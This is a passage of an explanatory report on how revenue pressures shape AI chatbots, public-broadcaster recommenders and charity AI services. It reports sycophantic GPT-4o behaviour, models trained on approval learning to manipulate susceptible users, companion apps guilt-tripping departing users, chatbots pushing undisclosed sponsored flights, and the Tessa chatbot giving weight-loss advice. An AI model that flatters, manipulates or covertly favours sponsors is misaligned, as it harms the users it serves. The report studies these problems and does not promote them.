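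*Sam Altman's sprint to correct OpenAI's direction and fend off Google* (Schechner, Jin and Hagey, 2025) traces the reliance on users' preferences back to the original GPT-4o. The Wall Street Journal published the report in December 2025, after Altman had declared a "code red" over competition from Google. It describes a method OpenAI called LUPO, or "local user preference optimization", in which ChatGPT showed users pairs of answers millions of times a day and engineers trained the model on the users' choices. Early versions trained heavily this way were not much better at science or reasoning in OpenAI's own tests, but they did far better than expected on LM Arena, a public website where visitors compare answers from two models.

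Schechner and colleagues also report that internal dashboards showed how much GPT-4o had increased the number of daily users, and that managers praised the figures at staff meetings. One person who worked on the model called the increase a "wow" bump. Some employees had warned that relying too much on these signals could make the model unsafe, but engineers continued to use them in later updates.

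Much of this comes from unnamed employees, but two newspapers gathered it separately and it fits OpenAI's published account. Both reports describe a company that could measure how often people came back but had no test for flattery, and that relied on what it could measure when that conflicted with avoiding flattery. Neither report describes a manager who wanted a sycophantic chatbot.

### Do people prefer to be flattered?

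In 2024, Marcus Williams, Micah Carroll and colleagues trained language models on the approval of simulated users, played by other language models. The trained models learned to manipulate these users. Even when only 2% of the users were susceptible, a model could learn to identify and manipulate them while behaving normally with everyone else. It was unclear whether real people would reward the same behaviour. OpenAI's failed update has since confirmed that real users' clicks can favour agreeable answers, although the company hasn't reported that ChatGPT singled out vulnerable people.

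The best experiments on how flattery affects people are in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, by Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026). They first gave 11 models 2,000 posts from an online forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they behaved badly. Forum users had judged the writer to be in the wrong in every case, but the models sided with the writer 51% of the time on average.

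They then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In the most realistic one, 800 participants discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot that either endorsed or disapproved of their actions. Those who talked to the flattering chatbot rated themselves 25% more in the right and were 10% less willing to repair the relationship. The effects were larger when participants only imagined being in a dispute. Participants also rated the flattering answers 9% to 15% higher for quality and said they were about 13% more likely to return to the flattering chatbot for similar questions.

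Making the writing style warmer or more neutral made no significant difference to how much the answers swayed people's judgement. This matters for the GPT-4o case, where testers had focused on tone and style, because a developer could remove the gushing language and leave most of the harm in place.

The experiments have two limits that affect what they imply about revenue. Participants said they intended to return, but they may not have done so. The experiments also had no neutral chatbot for comparison, so some people may have been avoiding a critic more than seeking a flatterer, and a tactful critic might keep more of its users. OpenAI's A/B test partly addresses the first limit, since people did return more often to HH, but HH may have differed from the other versions in ways besides flattery.

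### Heavier use and loneliness

A usage target would do little damage if people who used a chatbot more were also better off. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu et al., 2025) reports a trial in which researchers from MIT and OpenAI asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They randomly assigned participants to use text, a neutral voice or a more expressive "engaging" voice, and to discuss personal topics, impersonal topics or whatever they liked.

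The engaging voice increased use of ChatGPT to 6.2 minutes a day, compared with 4.4 for text. Among people who used it for the same amount of time, those with either voice were slightly less lonely and less emotionally dependent on it than those with text. However, this comparison leaves out any harm the voice might do by making people talk for longer.

In a month-long trial, people who spent more time with ChatGPT each day ended up lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable, even after the researchers adjusted for their starting levels. Participants chose how long to talk, so a bad month may have led them to use ChatGPT more. OpenAI says these correlations do not show causation. The trial also had no group without a chatbot, so it can't show whether using ChatGPT was better or worse than not using it.

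Even if loneliness drives use and not the reverse, the result is evidence against treating usage as a proxy for benefit. The heaviest users were on average doing worst, and a company with a usage target would count them as its product's greatest successes.

### Companion apps that discourage leaving

Companion apps sell friendship or romance with an AI character, so their income depends on people wanting to stay. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) tested what six such apps do when a user says goodbye. In 200 conversations per app, GPT-4o played the user, exchanged four messages with a character and then said it was leaving. Two people read each reply for signs of emotional manipulation, such as making the user feel guilty, hinting at something the user would miss, or describing the character grabbing the user's arm.

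| App | Carries advertising | Sells premium extras | Manipulative replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| PolyBuzz | Yes | Yes | 59% |
| Talkie | Yes | Yes | 57% |
| Replika | No | Yes | 31% |
| Character.ai | No | Yes | 26.5% |
| Chai | Yes | Yes | 13.5% |
| Flourish | No | No | 0% |

The result for Flourish, a wellbeing app run by a public benefit corporation, fits the idea that revenue drives the manipulation, but Flourish differs from the other apps in purpose, audience and legal form as well as income. Advertising doesn't explain much among the five commercial apps, since Chai carries ads and had the lowest rate of manipulation. Users create many of the characters on some of the apps, and a person who writes a jealous boyfriend may want him to protest when they leave. De Freitas and colleagues did not see how the companies trained their models or chose between versions.

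An experiment showed that manipulative replies to a goodbye keep people chatting, at least for a few minutes. In it, 1,161 people chatted with an AI companion called Jessie for 15 minutes, said goodbye and received one of six replies. Those who received a polite farewell stayed for 16 seconds on average and sent 0.23 messages. Those who were told that Jessie had one more thing to say stayed for 98 seconds and sent 3.6 messages. The researchers attributed the extra messages to curiosity and anger, and found no sign that enjoyment played a part. In a sample of people who kept writing after a manipulative reply, three-quarters repeated that they wanted to leave.

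In a further experiment, the manipulative farewells made people more inclined to stop using the app and criticise it to others. A company that tracked minutes per session would keep them, while one that tracked subscriptions over a year might drop them. Both would be pursuing revenue, so the app's behaviour depends heavily on which metric the product team chooses.

### Advertising inside answers

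A company can also bring its commercial interests into a model's answers without training, by putting them in the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation. In *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) told 23 models to help customers book flights and to favour certain airlines that paid commission, but left the final choice to the model. Each customer had two options, a cheap flight and a sponsored one that cost nearly twice as much.

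Eighteen of the 23 models recommended the more expensive, sponsored flight more than half the time. The rate was 83% for Grok 4.1 Fast, 50% for GPT-5.1 and 28% for Claude 4.5 Opus. On average, the models recommended it to 64% of customers who seemed well off and 49% of those who seemed poor, so many of them weighed the customer's interests to some extent. Although Claude 4.5 Opus recommended the sponsored flight less often than most models, it failed to disclose the sponsorship 98% of the time in a related test.

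*Ads in AI Chatbots?* shows how models respond to a commercial instruction, but it doesn't show that any company gives one. A replication with 12 models, *Just Ask for a Table* (2026), found that users could remove the instruction's effect by asking for a comparison, in a request of about thirty tokens (roughly two dozen words). The exception was sponsored products that would harm the user, such as predatory loans, which GPT-5.1 recommended 71% of the time in the original tests. People who urgently need a loan are probably among the least likely to know to ask for a comparison.

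Labelling sponsored products seems to offer limited protection against a chatbot's persuasion. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026), one in five of the products on offer was sponsored, so 20% of participants would have picked a sponsored one by chance. When a chatbot actively promoted the sponsored products, 55.5% chose one, even though it was labelled and the researchers had warned them beforehand. Participants valued their choices at least as much as people no chatbot had tried to persuade. If that holds elsewhere, satisfaction scores would not show that advertising had changed anyone's decision.

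Companies have so far been more cautious than these experiments. Qiu and Mei (2026), in *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention*, point out that the major systems keep a visible boundary between advertisements and answers. There may be commercial pressure to blur that boundary, because people often fail to notice advertising woven into the text. *LLMAdBench* (2026) notes that the same advertisement can feel intrusive once it is labelled. OpenAI, which began selling advertising in ChatGPT in early 2026, says that ads do not influence its answers. In March it reported that the ads had no effect on its measures of consumer trust and that few people dismissed them.

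Keeping advertisers out of an AI system's answers prevents the kind of bias that Wu and colleagues found, but the organisation still has advertising's usual incentive to prolong use. That incentive would influence which model version the organisation chooses, and a user could not detect this by looking for bias in a single answer.

### What the companies say in reply

OpenAI denies that it tries to hold people's attention. In *What we’re optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025), it says it cares less about time spent or clicks than about whether people leave having done what they came for. It says it also tracks whether they return daily, weekly or monthly, because that shows the product is useful. It adds that people ChatGPT helps may decide to subscribe.

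People do return to tools that work, and a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong. A model trained without users' ratings might give correct answers that nobody could follow. In the experiments by Cheng and colleagues, flattery raised quality ratings by 15% at most, so ratings could still largely reflect how good an answer is. Return visits are also a better sign of value than time spent, just as renewals are a better sign of a newspaper's value than page views.

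But how often people return is a measure of engagement, and a high return rate can mean either that a product is useful or that people depend on it. Someone who gets help with a tax form may not need to come back for a year, while someone who wants to know whether their friends are treating them badly may ask every evening. To tell these cases apart, OpenAI would have to check whether people had done what they came for, which it says it cares about most but which is much harder to count than return visits.

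Business customers who pay for working software have less reason to reward flattery, because they can run the software and see whether it works. Developers can also train a model on whether its code passes tests, so that part of the reward doesn't depend on human approval. A lab that earns most of its money this way should feel less pressure to please people, although it may face other pressures. Tests are also proxies, and a model can learn to pass them without solving the problem. Some businesses buy a model to talk to their own customers, as the airline-booking company did in Wu and colleagues' experiment. The business then wants sales, while the customer wants a cheap flight.

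### Which behaviour comes from revenue?

Sycophancy can arise without a commercial motive. In 2022, Ethan Perez and colleagues at Anthropic found that large language models tended to repeat a user's stated views even before any training on human ratings, probably because people who write online often agree with whoever they are addressing. A year later, Mrinank Sharma and colleagues, also mostly at Anthropic, found that human raters tended to favour answers that matched the user's views. The raters were doing a paid task, not deciding whether to renew a subscription. Anyone can download the weights of seven of the 11 models that Cheng and colleagues tested, so many people use those models without paying the developers a subscription.

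Revenue helps to explain how much sycophancy a company creates and tolerates. In the GPT-4o case, pressure to increase use gave OpenAI a reason to rely on its customers' clicks, and strong usage figures contributed to its decision to overrule the testers. The link is direct for sponsored recommendations, because the instruction to favour a sponsor exists only to make money. The evidence on companion apps is weaker. Manipulative farewells suit the companies' interests, but only their internal records could show whether anyone tested the farewells and kept them because users stayed longer.

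Many users disliked OpenAI's fix for the sycophancy problem. In August 2025 the company replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5, which was less agreeable and, according to psychiatrists at Stanford, better at recognising mental health problems. Users complained that it was cold, and Schechner and colleagues report that Altman brought GPT-4o back for paying subscribers. In October Turley told employees that the safer model wasn't connecting with users, and circulated a goal of 5% more daily users by the end of the year. In a "code red" memo in December, Altman asked for "better use of user signals", the kind of training data that had contributed to the problem in April. OpenAI replied that it balances such feedback with expert review and extensive testing, and that it had adjusted its training to keep users' ratings from having too much influence.

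The company did keep GPT-5, the less agreeable model, as its default while it was losing ground to competitors. It missed its target of one billion weekly users by the end of 2025, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Misses Its Own User and Sales Goals, WSJ Reports* (2026), though nobody has shown that GPT-5's manner was a reason. In early 2026 it also announced that it would retire GPT-4o for good, despite protests from users who had grown attached to it. Fortune (2026) reported that only 0.1% of ChatGPT's users still chose GPT-4o each day by then, so the decision put little revenue at risk.

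## Do public broadcasters that use AI keep to their remit when they compete for attention?

The BBC's Royal Charter commits it to serving all audiences with impartial, high-quality and distinctive output that informs, educates and entertains. The Charter spells this out in five public purposes, which include supporting learning at all ages and reflecting the UK's diverse communities. Public broadcasters elsewhere have similar duties. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Inform, educate, entertain... and recommend* (2022) lists six values that the law requires them to serve: universality, independence, excellence, diversity, accountability and innovation.

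The BBC has strong reasons to want more viewing, even though its UK public services carry no advertising and nobody pays it for an extra hour. British households need a TV licence only if they watch live television or use iPlayer, the BBC's streaming service, so a household that switches entirely to Netflix can stop paying. In that respect the licence fee works more like a subscription than a tax. Politicians also judge the BBC by its reach, the share of the population that uses it. *Britain's Story* (2025), the UK government's consultation paper on the BBC's next charter, highlights that 94% of adults use BBC services each month.

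A recommender system trained on viewing can raise viewing figures at the expense of other parts of the remit. Suppose a viewer finishes 60% of the thrillers that iPlayer suggests and 20% of the documentaries. Suggesting ten thrillers would lead to six finished programmes on average, while suggesting seven thrillers and three documentaries would lead to 4.8, a fifth fewer. A system built to maximise viewing would drop the documentaries, even though nobody at the broadcaster had decided to stop showing them to people who like thrillers.

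### Growth first or breadth first

*Public service algorithms* (Iordache, Martin and Johnson, 2025) draws on interviews with 16 managers and specialists at the BBC and VRT, the public broadcaster for Dutch-speaking Belgium. VRT's contract with the Flemish government requires it to develop a recommender that broadens people's tastes. British regulation contains no such requirement, although the BBC has promised to build its algorithms around impartiality, breadth and depth.

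VRT gives each user a "taste score" based on six categories, most of them genres. The score is 0 if someone watches only one category and 100 if they divide their viewing evenly among all six. The recommender then nudges people towards other categories while staying close to what they like. The Flemish media regulator found that scores doubled in late 2022 among users who had started with low ones. Some of that rise may have happened without the recommender, because people whose viewing is unusually narrow in one month often watch more widely in the next. The regulator also noted that editors' choices had contributed. Measuring the recommender's effect would require a comparison with similar users who didn't get the nudges.

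Some VRT staff saw the duty as a handicap. A market research adviser told Iordache and colleagues that a commercial company could just give people more of the same. The manager of VRT's streaming service said that colleagues in the data team no longer talked much about broadening tastes, because the algorithm was in place and they had other priorities. Another manager said it wasn't clear which number VRT should use to judge the service. Although the purpose set out in the contract was built into the software, it had not become the target staff worked towards.

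The BBC's chief product officer wanted the recommender to start with what people like, to show them the BBC is worth having, and to add breadth afterwards. The officer described a public service algorithm as "that trade-off between growth and breadth". BBC managers could defend growth as part of the remit, since a universal service needs people to use it. That makes drift from the remit hard to identify, because a recommender that gives people more of the same can serve universality while undermining diversity. Putting growth first is also risky for a broadcaster that is losing viewers, because it may never get to the stage of adding breadth.

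VRT's contract is a more likely explanation for the difference between the two broadcasters than commercial income, although they also differ in size and in the markets they serve. In 2023 VRT got 40% of its revenue from sources other than government funding, while the BBC got 32% from sources other than the licence fee.

Editors at both organisations limit what the algorithms can do. They choose much of iPlayer's home page, and the BBC's recommenders include "business rules" that block old items or show programmes about suicide and eating disorders only when they are highly relevant. These rules help prevent harm, but editors can use them to promote popular programmes as easily as diverse ones. The principles for generative AI that the BBC published in 2023 commit it to acting in the public's interest, putting talent and creativity first, and being open about its use of AI, but a recommender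 could follow all three and still show only thrillers to someone who likes them.

Sveriges Radio, Sweden's public radio broadcaster, relies more directly on editors' judgement. Its editors rate each news item for news value and for how long it will stay relevant, and its software uses the ratings to rank items in the app. An important report can therefore appear near the top even if few people click on it. Relying on editors brings back the weakness of newsrooms before the internet, where a story could do well because it impressed other journalists.

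### What ZDF publishes

ZDF, a German national public broadcaster, has a public website that explains its recommendation algorithms and discusses their weaknesses. In a 2022 conference talk, *Translating the Public Service Media Remit into Metrics and Algorithms*, ZDF called the remit the most important driver of its work on recommendations. In a presentation about the site, Grün (2023) listed two groups of metrics. The "classic" metrics include viewing volume and the share of recommendations that people click. The public value metrics are diversity, coverage (how much of the catalogue the system recommends), novelty, and serendipity (finding something unexpected that one likes).

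In early results from one personalised part of ZDF's streaming service, the automated positions showed 150 different items a day and attracted many clicks. But that figure counts items across all users, so it doesn't measure how varied any one person's recommendations were.

Few organisations tell outsiders this much about their internal targets, and doing so makes drift easier to detect. But a list of metrics can't show which one takes priority when they conflict. OpenAI had good reasons to worry about sycophancy in April 2025 and still released the version of ChatGPT that did best with users. It would help if ZDF also published a record of the times it rejected an algorithm for reducing diversity even though it raised viewing.

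Broadcasters have less control when they publish on other companies' platforms. Social media videos from ARD, Germany's other main public broadcaster, were streamed about 8.3 billion times on Facebook and YouTube in 2021, according to the German media journal epd medien (2022). The journal pointed out a conflict in this strategy, since public broadcasters want to uphold their standards both in what they make for social networks and in how it spreads. They can control what they make, but the platform's ranking rule determines who sees it.

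### How to put a number on diversity

Computer scientists have often measured diversity by how different the items in a list are. By that measure, a list containing a cookery programme and a football match can score well even if it offers only one political view. *Recommenders with a mission* (2020) proposed five measures tied more closely to the role of news in a democracy. *Leveraging Media Frames to Improve Normative Diversity in News Recommendations* (2025) lists them as calibration, fragmentation, representation, activation and alternative voices. Fragmentation, for example, is how much recommendations differ between users.

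A later framework called RADio puts such measures on a common scale by comparing two distributions. For representation, one distribution could be the mix of subjects in the whole catalogue (P) and the other the mix in the recommendations (Q). RADio usually compares them with a formula called the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

D = ½ Σ P log₂(P/M) + ½ Σ Q log₂(Q/M).

M is the average of P and Q for each category, and Σ means adding up the results for all categories. A category with a share of zero adds nothing to its sum. D is 0 if the two mixes are identical and 1 if they have no categories in common.

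Take a catalogue with three categories and two possible lists of recommendations.

| | Catalogue | List A | List B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entertainment | 50% | 80% | 20% |
| News | 30% | 20% | 20% |
| Education | 20% | 0% | 60% |
| Divergence from catalogue | 0 | 0.13 | 0.13 |

For List A, the averages are 65%, 25% and 10%. The first sum is 0.090 and the second is 0.175, so D, half their total, is 0.13. List B gets the same score, although it is mostly education and List A contains none. The score also looks low for a list that has dropped one of the BBC's public purposes. A broadcaster that tracked only D could miss this, so it would also need to check each category.

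RADio can also give more weight to items near the top of a list. If each item's weight is one divided by its rank, the first of ten items has 34% of the total weight and the tenth only 3%, so a broadcaster couldn't improve its score much by putting one documentary in last place.

*Democratizing News Recommenders* (2025) says that a high or low score is neither good nor bad in itself. Which is better depends on the broadcaster's purpose. *Diversity of What?* (2024) draws on legal scholar Natali Helberger's four models of diversity: liberal, deliberative, participatory and critical. Under the deliberative model, citizens should debate the same issues, so low fragmentation is preferable. Under the liberal model, a recommender should help people follow their own interests, so high fragmentation is acceptable. A board or legislature, rather than the engineers who compute the score, has to decide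 what it should be.

### Does diversity cost clicks?

The best available test comes from ARD. In *Balanced Public Service Media Recommendation Trade-offs with a Light Carbon Footprint*, Hauck, Huber and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 109,318 registered users of ARD's streaming service to five groups for two weeks. Three groups got personalised recommendations, each from a different algorithm: a neural network, a statistical method called matrix factorisation, or the simplest, "nearest neighbour", which suggested programmes that shared viewers with those a person had already watched. Of the other two groups, one got random programmes and the other got a fixed list chosen by editors.

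| | Recommendations clicked | Share of programme played | Catalogue recommended | Recommendations among the most popular 2% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.95% | 36.8% | 100% | 44.5% |
| Editors' list | 1.20% | 32.7% | 3.6% | 98.0% |
| Neural network | 3.60% | 44.7% | 74.4% | 84.2% |
| Matrix factorisation | 3.60% | 45.3% | 70.4% | 80.8% |
| Nearest neighbour | 3.87% | 49.7% | 78.6% | 79.4% |

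The nearest-neighbour method did best on viewing among the personalised algorithms. Its lead in clicks could be due to chance, but its lead in the share of each programme played was statistically significant. It also recommended the most of the catalogue and relied least on hits. Hauck and colleagues had expected public value and engagement to conflict, but they did not on these two measures. Earlier tests on past viewing data had favoured the neural network, so ARD might have chosen a worse system without the live trial.

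The results differed for diversity within each person's list. The nearest-neighbour method scored lowest, at 0.59, compared with 0.62 for matrix factorisation and 0.71 for random programmes. The gaps between the algorithms are small. The description of the measure is also confusing, because Hauck and colleagues define it as the average similarity between items but treat a higher number as more diverse.

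Coverage can also be high when nobody watches a wider range of programmes. If the system recommends every thriller to thriller fans and every documentary to documentary fans, it covers both genres fully without broadening either group's viewing. The trial therefore doesn't show that thriller fans can get more documentaries without a trade-off. All three algorithms learned from past viewing, and none had diversity as a goal. To measure any trade-off, ARD would have to run the same algorithm with and without a deliberate push towards unfamiliar programmes, and follow viewers for longer than two weeks.

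The editors' list did badly on clicks and coverage, but the comparison put it at a disadvantage because ARD retrained the algorithms every other day and never updated the list during the trial. Editors may also put a programme on the front page because they think the public should know about it, which clicks don't measure.

### What US stations did when federal money ended

In July 2025 President Trump signed a law that ended six decades of federal funding for public broadcasting in the United States. The Corporation for Public Broadcasting, which had passed the money on to local stations, has since shut down. After losing the funding, South Dakota Public Broadcasting cancelled a public affairs show and laid off its host, Lori Walsh. Folkenflik (2026) reports in *Rage-giving, innovation and cuts* that listeners then gave so much money that Walsh could return as a podcaster.

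The station dropped a public affairs programme because it lost public money, and donations brought back part of what it had lost. But donors rescued a host they already knew. A programme that had not yet begun, or one whose listeners had little to give, would have had fewer defenders. Donations made in anger at a political decision may also fall once the anger fades. Folkenflik describes innovation as well as cuts at stations across the country, so one cancelled show can't represent them all.

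### How should the BBC make up for lost income?

The BBC's licence fee income has fallen by more than 30% in real terms over a decade. The number of households with a licence dropped from 26.2 million in 2017/18 to 23.8 million by late 2025. In its annual report of July 2026, the BBC called the current system "no longer sustainable" but did not back a replacement (Meier, 2026, *BBC Urges Government to Modernise Funding Model*). The present charter expires at the end of 2027, so ministers have to decide how to fund the BBC from 2028.

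One option is to sell more. The BBC's commercial businesses, which make programmes for other companies and sell rights abroad, had revenue of £2.2 billion in 2024/25, but they passed only £161 million to the BBC's public services, about 4% of the £3.8 billion from the licence fee. If they doubled in size at the same margin, they would add only another 4%. Closing a gap as large as the BBC's this way would take very large growth, and might require more programmes chosen for their appeal to foreign buyers.

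The consultation paper also includes options for advertising, either on a few online pages and older programmes or on all BBC output. Advertising would keep programmes free to all, but would give the BBC a direct financial reason to keep people watching longer. A broadcaster can carry advertising and still have a public service remit, as ITV, Channel 4 and Channel 5 do. The government mainly worries that the BBC would take income from those channels and weaken public service television as a whole.

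A third option is a top-up subscription. In the milder version, people would pay for older programmes. In the more radical one, news, factual and children's programmes would stay free while some drama and entertainment went behind a paywall. That would protect the genres that need public money most, but it would separate the news from some of the drama that draws viewers in, so recommenders could no longer lead every viewer from one to the other. The MRC, a campaign group, opposes any advertising or subscription on the BBC's UK public services. Nobody has tried either on those services, so the cases for and against still rest on argument and forecasts.

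Ministers have ruled out funding the BBC through general taxation, a new household tax or a levy on streaming companies. In late November 2026 the Sunday Times reported that Lisa Nandy, the culture secretary, planned to make subscribers to Netflix and similar services pay the £180 licence fee from 2028, whether or not they watch the BBC. She was expected to announce the plan before Christmas (Inquisitr, *Netflix subscribers would pay £180 BBC licence fee under Nandy plan*, 2026). The research firm Ampere Analysis estimates that the plan could bring in an extra £1.6 billion a year (Priestley, *Adding streaming to the licence fee could give BBC additional £1.6 billion*, 2026). That may be optimistic, because it would require almost nine million more licences at £180 each, and only about five million UK households don't have one.

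This plan would weaken the link between viewing and income more than the others would, because a household couldn't avoid the fee by switching to Netflix. It could also make reach more important politically, since people who pay for a service they never use tend to object. More than 600,000 people had signed a petition against the idea by 1 December, according to *PM says TV licence fee must be "fair to everyone"* (Hibbs, 2026). The prime minister, Andy Burnham, told MPs on 30 November that the government had not made a decision.

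### Selling the archive to AI companies

The BBC could also earn income by licensing its large archive to AI companies to train models. In the consultation paper, the government says it wants to explore whether this would fit the BBC's remit. In 2023 the BBC blocked OpenAI's web crawler from its sites, and in 2025 it threatened to sue the AI search company Perplexity for using its material without permission. Both steps protect the value of its content but leave open whether the BBC should license it.

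AI companies would probably pay the BBC little compared with the licence fee. A deal the size of the New York Times's with Amazon would bring in about 0.5% of what the fee does, too little to give an AI company much power over the BBC. A smaller broadcaster that had just lost its public funding would be more vulnerable to this influence, and might hesitate to report critically on a company that was paying its staff.

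The larger conflict is that licensing its reporting to AI companies could help the BBC inform the public while weakening the main argument for funding it. If an AI assistant answers questions using BBC reporting, more people may get accurate news, which serves the BBC's first public purpose. But they may not visit the BBC or know that the news came from it. A household that gets its news this way and watches only Netflix has less reason to support the licence fee. The BBC could ask for prominent credit and links, but people rarely click on the links in Google's AI summaries.

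Households have already paid for the archive through the licence fee, so they might reasonably expect British schools or small companies to get access on easier terms than a large AI lab. An exclusive contract with one lab would bring in more money but benefit the public less.

### Charter, regulator and settlement

The BBC's charter makes it hard for the broadcaster to abandon a purpose quietly, but ministers can rewrite the charter. The 2017 version removed a purpose about bringing the benefits of new technology to the public. Spending on research and development then fell, and the BBC's principal research engineer said it had become harder to justify as income declined. Because the purpose was removed in the same period that income fell, it is hard to know how much the wording mattered. A purpose in the charter probably helps staff defend work when managers are looking for cuts.

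Because its charter expires, the BBC must also regularly persuade the government of the day to renew it. The BBC has asked for a permanent charter, but Nandy has said that ministers will still renegotiate its structure and funding periodically, according to Seenit's *BBC Charter Review 2026*. In October 2026 a House of Commons committee called for an end to political appointments to the BBC's board (UK Parliament, *BBC Royal Charter Review*, 2026). UK Parliament's *Time for a “bold, confident and unapologetic” approach* (2026) records a House of Lords committee's warning that any new duties must come with either enough money or an admission that the BBC will do less elsewhere. Without either, managers would have to decide which parts of the remit to neglect, and nobody would have openly agreed to the change.

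Ofcom, the independent regulator, can enforce duties that it can count. At least half of the BBC's hours of network television must be made outside the London area, and in 2024/25 the figure was 68%. But targets like this are proxies too. A 2024 study for Screen Scotland found that, of the 15 companies that made the most programmes counted as Scottish under Ofcom's rules, only five were founded and headquartered in Scotland. The BBC later promised to go well beyond the rules. A quota for diverse recommendations could fail in the same way if the recommender always put the documentary in tenth place. VRT's contract at least gives its regulator something to check, whereas Ofcom has no equivalent duty to enforce on iPlayer's recommender.

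The third protection is a multi-year funding settlement. British ministers set the licence fee for five or six years at a time, so they can't easily punish the BBC for a critical report by cutting its income the following month. The BBC's real income from the fee still fell by nearly a third under these settlements. The drop of about 8% in licences sold over the decade explains only part of this. Ministers also let the price fall behind inflation, partly by freezing it for two years from 2022. A long settlement can therefore lock in a gradual cut. The US Congress had also tried to protect its broadcasters by approving their money two years in advance, but the 2025 law took back $1.1 billion it had already approved.

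## What happens when charities offer AI services that must pay their way?

An AI service costs a charity money every time somebody uses it, whereas a recorded lesson online costs little extra when another thousand people watch it. Charities have no licence fee to cover this, but they can look for donors, charge for the service, or sell something it produces, such as data. Some charities instead use AI to cut the cost of work they already do, which puts a different kind of pressure on their mission.

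### Crisis Text Line's conversations

Since 2013, volunteers at the US charity Crisis Text Line have answered text messages from people in distress. Texters pay nothing, so the charity has relied heavily on foundations and other donors. In *Crisis Text Line, from my perspective* (2022), danah boyd, a technology researcher and founding director of the charity, recalls that foundation staff always wanted it to find other sources of money. Large technology companies sent it users in crisis but often paid it nothing. The board refused to sell the charity's data outright. Billing insurers also worried boyd, because many texters had no insurance and insurers really wanted the data.

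The charity's founder, Nancy Lublin, suggested selling companies the kind of training its volunteers received. The directors feared this would distract staff from the crisis service, so they let Lublin start a separate company, Loris, and the charity kept a large stake. They also gave Loris controlled access to anonymised conversations. In a blog post quoted by Truth or Fiction, the charity called this a "new path to sustainability" for nonprofits and asked why anyone would sell T-shirts "when you can sell the thing your organization does best".

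By boyd's account, the directors expected Loris to build training tools that would improve mental health more broadly, and some also hoped for dividends. But Loris used the data to develop AI systems that help customer service agents understand customers' feelings, according to the BBC's *Mental health helpline ends data-sharing relationship*.

In June 2020 staff raised serious concerns about how the charity was run. Its leadership changed, boyd became chair, and the board ordered audits of security, data governance and ethics. The board also froze the agreement with Loris, but put off deciding whether to end it until a new chief executive was in place.

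Politico exposed the arrangement on 28 January 2022. A former volunteer had already campaigned publicly against it, but the charity had not stopped. EPIC (2022), a privacy group that had supported the charity's work with academic researchers, said that commercial use of crisis messages "crosses an ethical line". According to Vice, the charity first accused Politico of cherry-picking, then reversed its position after a request from the Federal Communications Commission, the US communications regulator. On 31 January, the charity announced in *An Update on Data Privacy, Our Community and Our Service* (2022) that it had stopped sharing data and had asked Loris to delete the data it held.

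The crisis service continued throughout, and the charity had advertised its link with Loris, so this was not hidden mission drift. But texters, the people most affected, were the least likely to know about it. They had accepted terms of service that allowed such uses of their data, but boyd concedes that nobody in crisis reads those terms. The arrangement also damaged the charity's reputation, and Trujillo (2025), writing on the charity's behalf in a medical journal, reported that it had made no financial gain from sharing data with Loris.

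Crisis Text Line had become a differentiated hybrid, with Loris's sales meant to help fund the crisis service. The directors guarded against the commercial side absorbing money and staff by setting up a separate company, but Loris took data instead. Copying conversations costs almost nothing, so trustees who checked only the accounts would have seen no sign of it.

### Tessa and the eating disorders helpline

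The US National Eating Disorders Association supports people affected by eating disorders. Its helpline, which opened in 1999, let them call, text or message volunteers. The association had nothing to sell, and the pressure on it came from costs and demand. It told Fortune (2023) that people were waiting a week or more for information, which it considered unacceptable.

On 31 March 2023 the board's chair told the helpline's five paid staff that the board would wind down the service and move to a chatbot called Tessa. WHYY's *National Eating Disorders Association phases out human helpline, pivots to chatbot* reports that the staff had formally notified the association of their union only days earlier. One of them called the plan "union busting, plain and simple". *US eating disorder helpline takes down AI chatbot over harmful advice* (2023) reports that the union filed unfair labour practice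 charges.

Researchers had built the chatbot Tessa to help prevent eating disorders, using a limited set of prepared replies. Their studies found that it could improve users' body image but could also miss warning signs, such as someone saying they planned to starve themselves. Cass, the company that ran it, later added more advanced AI features. Michigan Public (2023) reports that these led Tessa to give weight-loss advice, which can be dangerous for someone with an eating disorder. Sharon Maxwell, who had heard about the plan to replace the helpline, tried the chatbot and published its replies.

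The association withdrew Tessa within a day of learning about the problem. Morris (2023), in *National Eating Disorder Association shuts down A.I. chatbot*, notes that this was less than a week after the association publicly announced the plan. Withdrawing Tessa did not bring back the helpline, so people who had relied on the volunteers now had neither service.

Replacing volunteers with software was drift only if the association also stopped trying to help some of the people it existed for. There is some evidence that it did. Tessa offered a prevention programme, while people who were already ill used the helpline to find treatment. A spokesperson told Gizmodo that Tessa was "simply a different program" and that the association had "moved on" from the helpline and would concentrate on its website. Unless the website helped the same people find treatment, the association had narrowed its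 purpose, though it had done so fairly openly.

Tessa's weight-loss advice is better described as a failure of oversight than as mission drift. Nobody at the association wanted the advice, and it didn't count toward any target. A supplier had changed the software, and the association either didn't test the new version or tested it badly.

### Khan Academy and the tutor that few pupils used

Khan Academy's mission is to provide a free, world-class education for anyone, anywhere. Its revenue was $117.5 million in the year to June 2025, with 77% coming from contributions and 19% from fees for its services, according to tax filings collected in ProPublica's *Khan Academy Inc*. The filings don't show how much of the fee income came from Khanmigo, the charity's AI tutor.

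| Year | Contributions | Fees for services | Total expenses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | $27.6 million | $17.2 million | $54.3 million |
| 2022 | $40.0 million | $12.9 million | $58.2 million |
| 2023 | $84.2 million | $12.1 million | $68.1 million |
| Year to June 2025 | $90.4 million | $22.2 million | $87.5 million |

In the most recent of these years, donations alone would have covered all expenses. That gives the managers more freedom to displease school districts than they had in 2019, when fees covered almost a third of costs. But donations fluctuate and expenses are now much higher, so another year like 2022 would make the fees important again.

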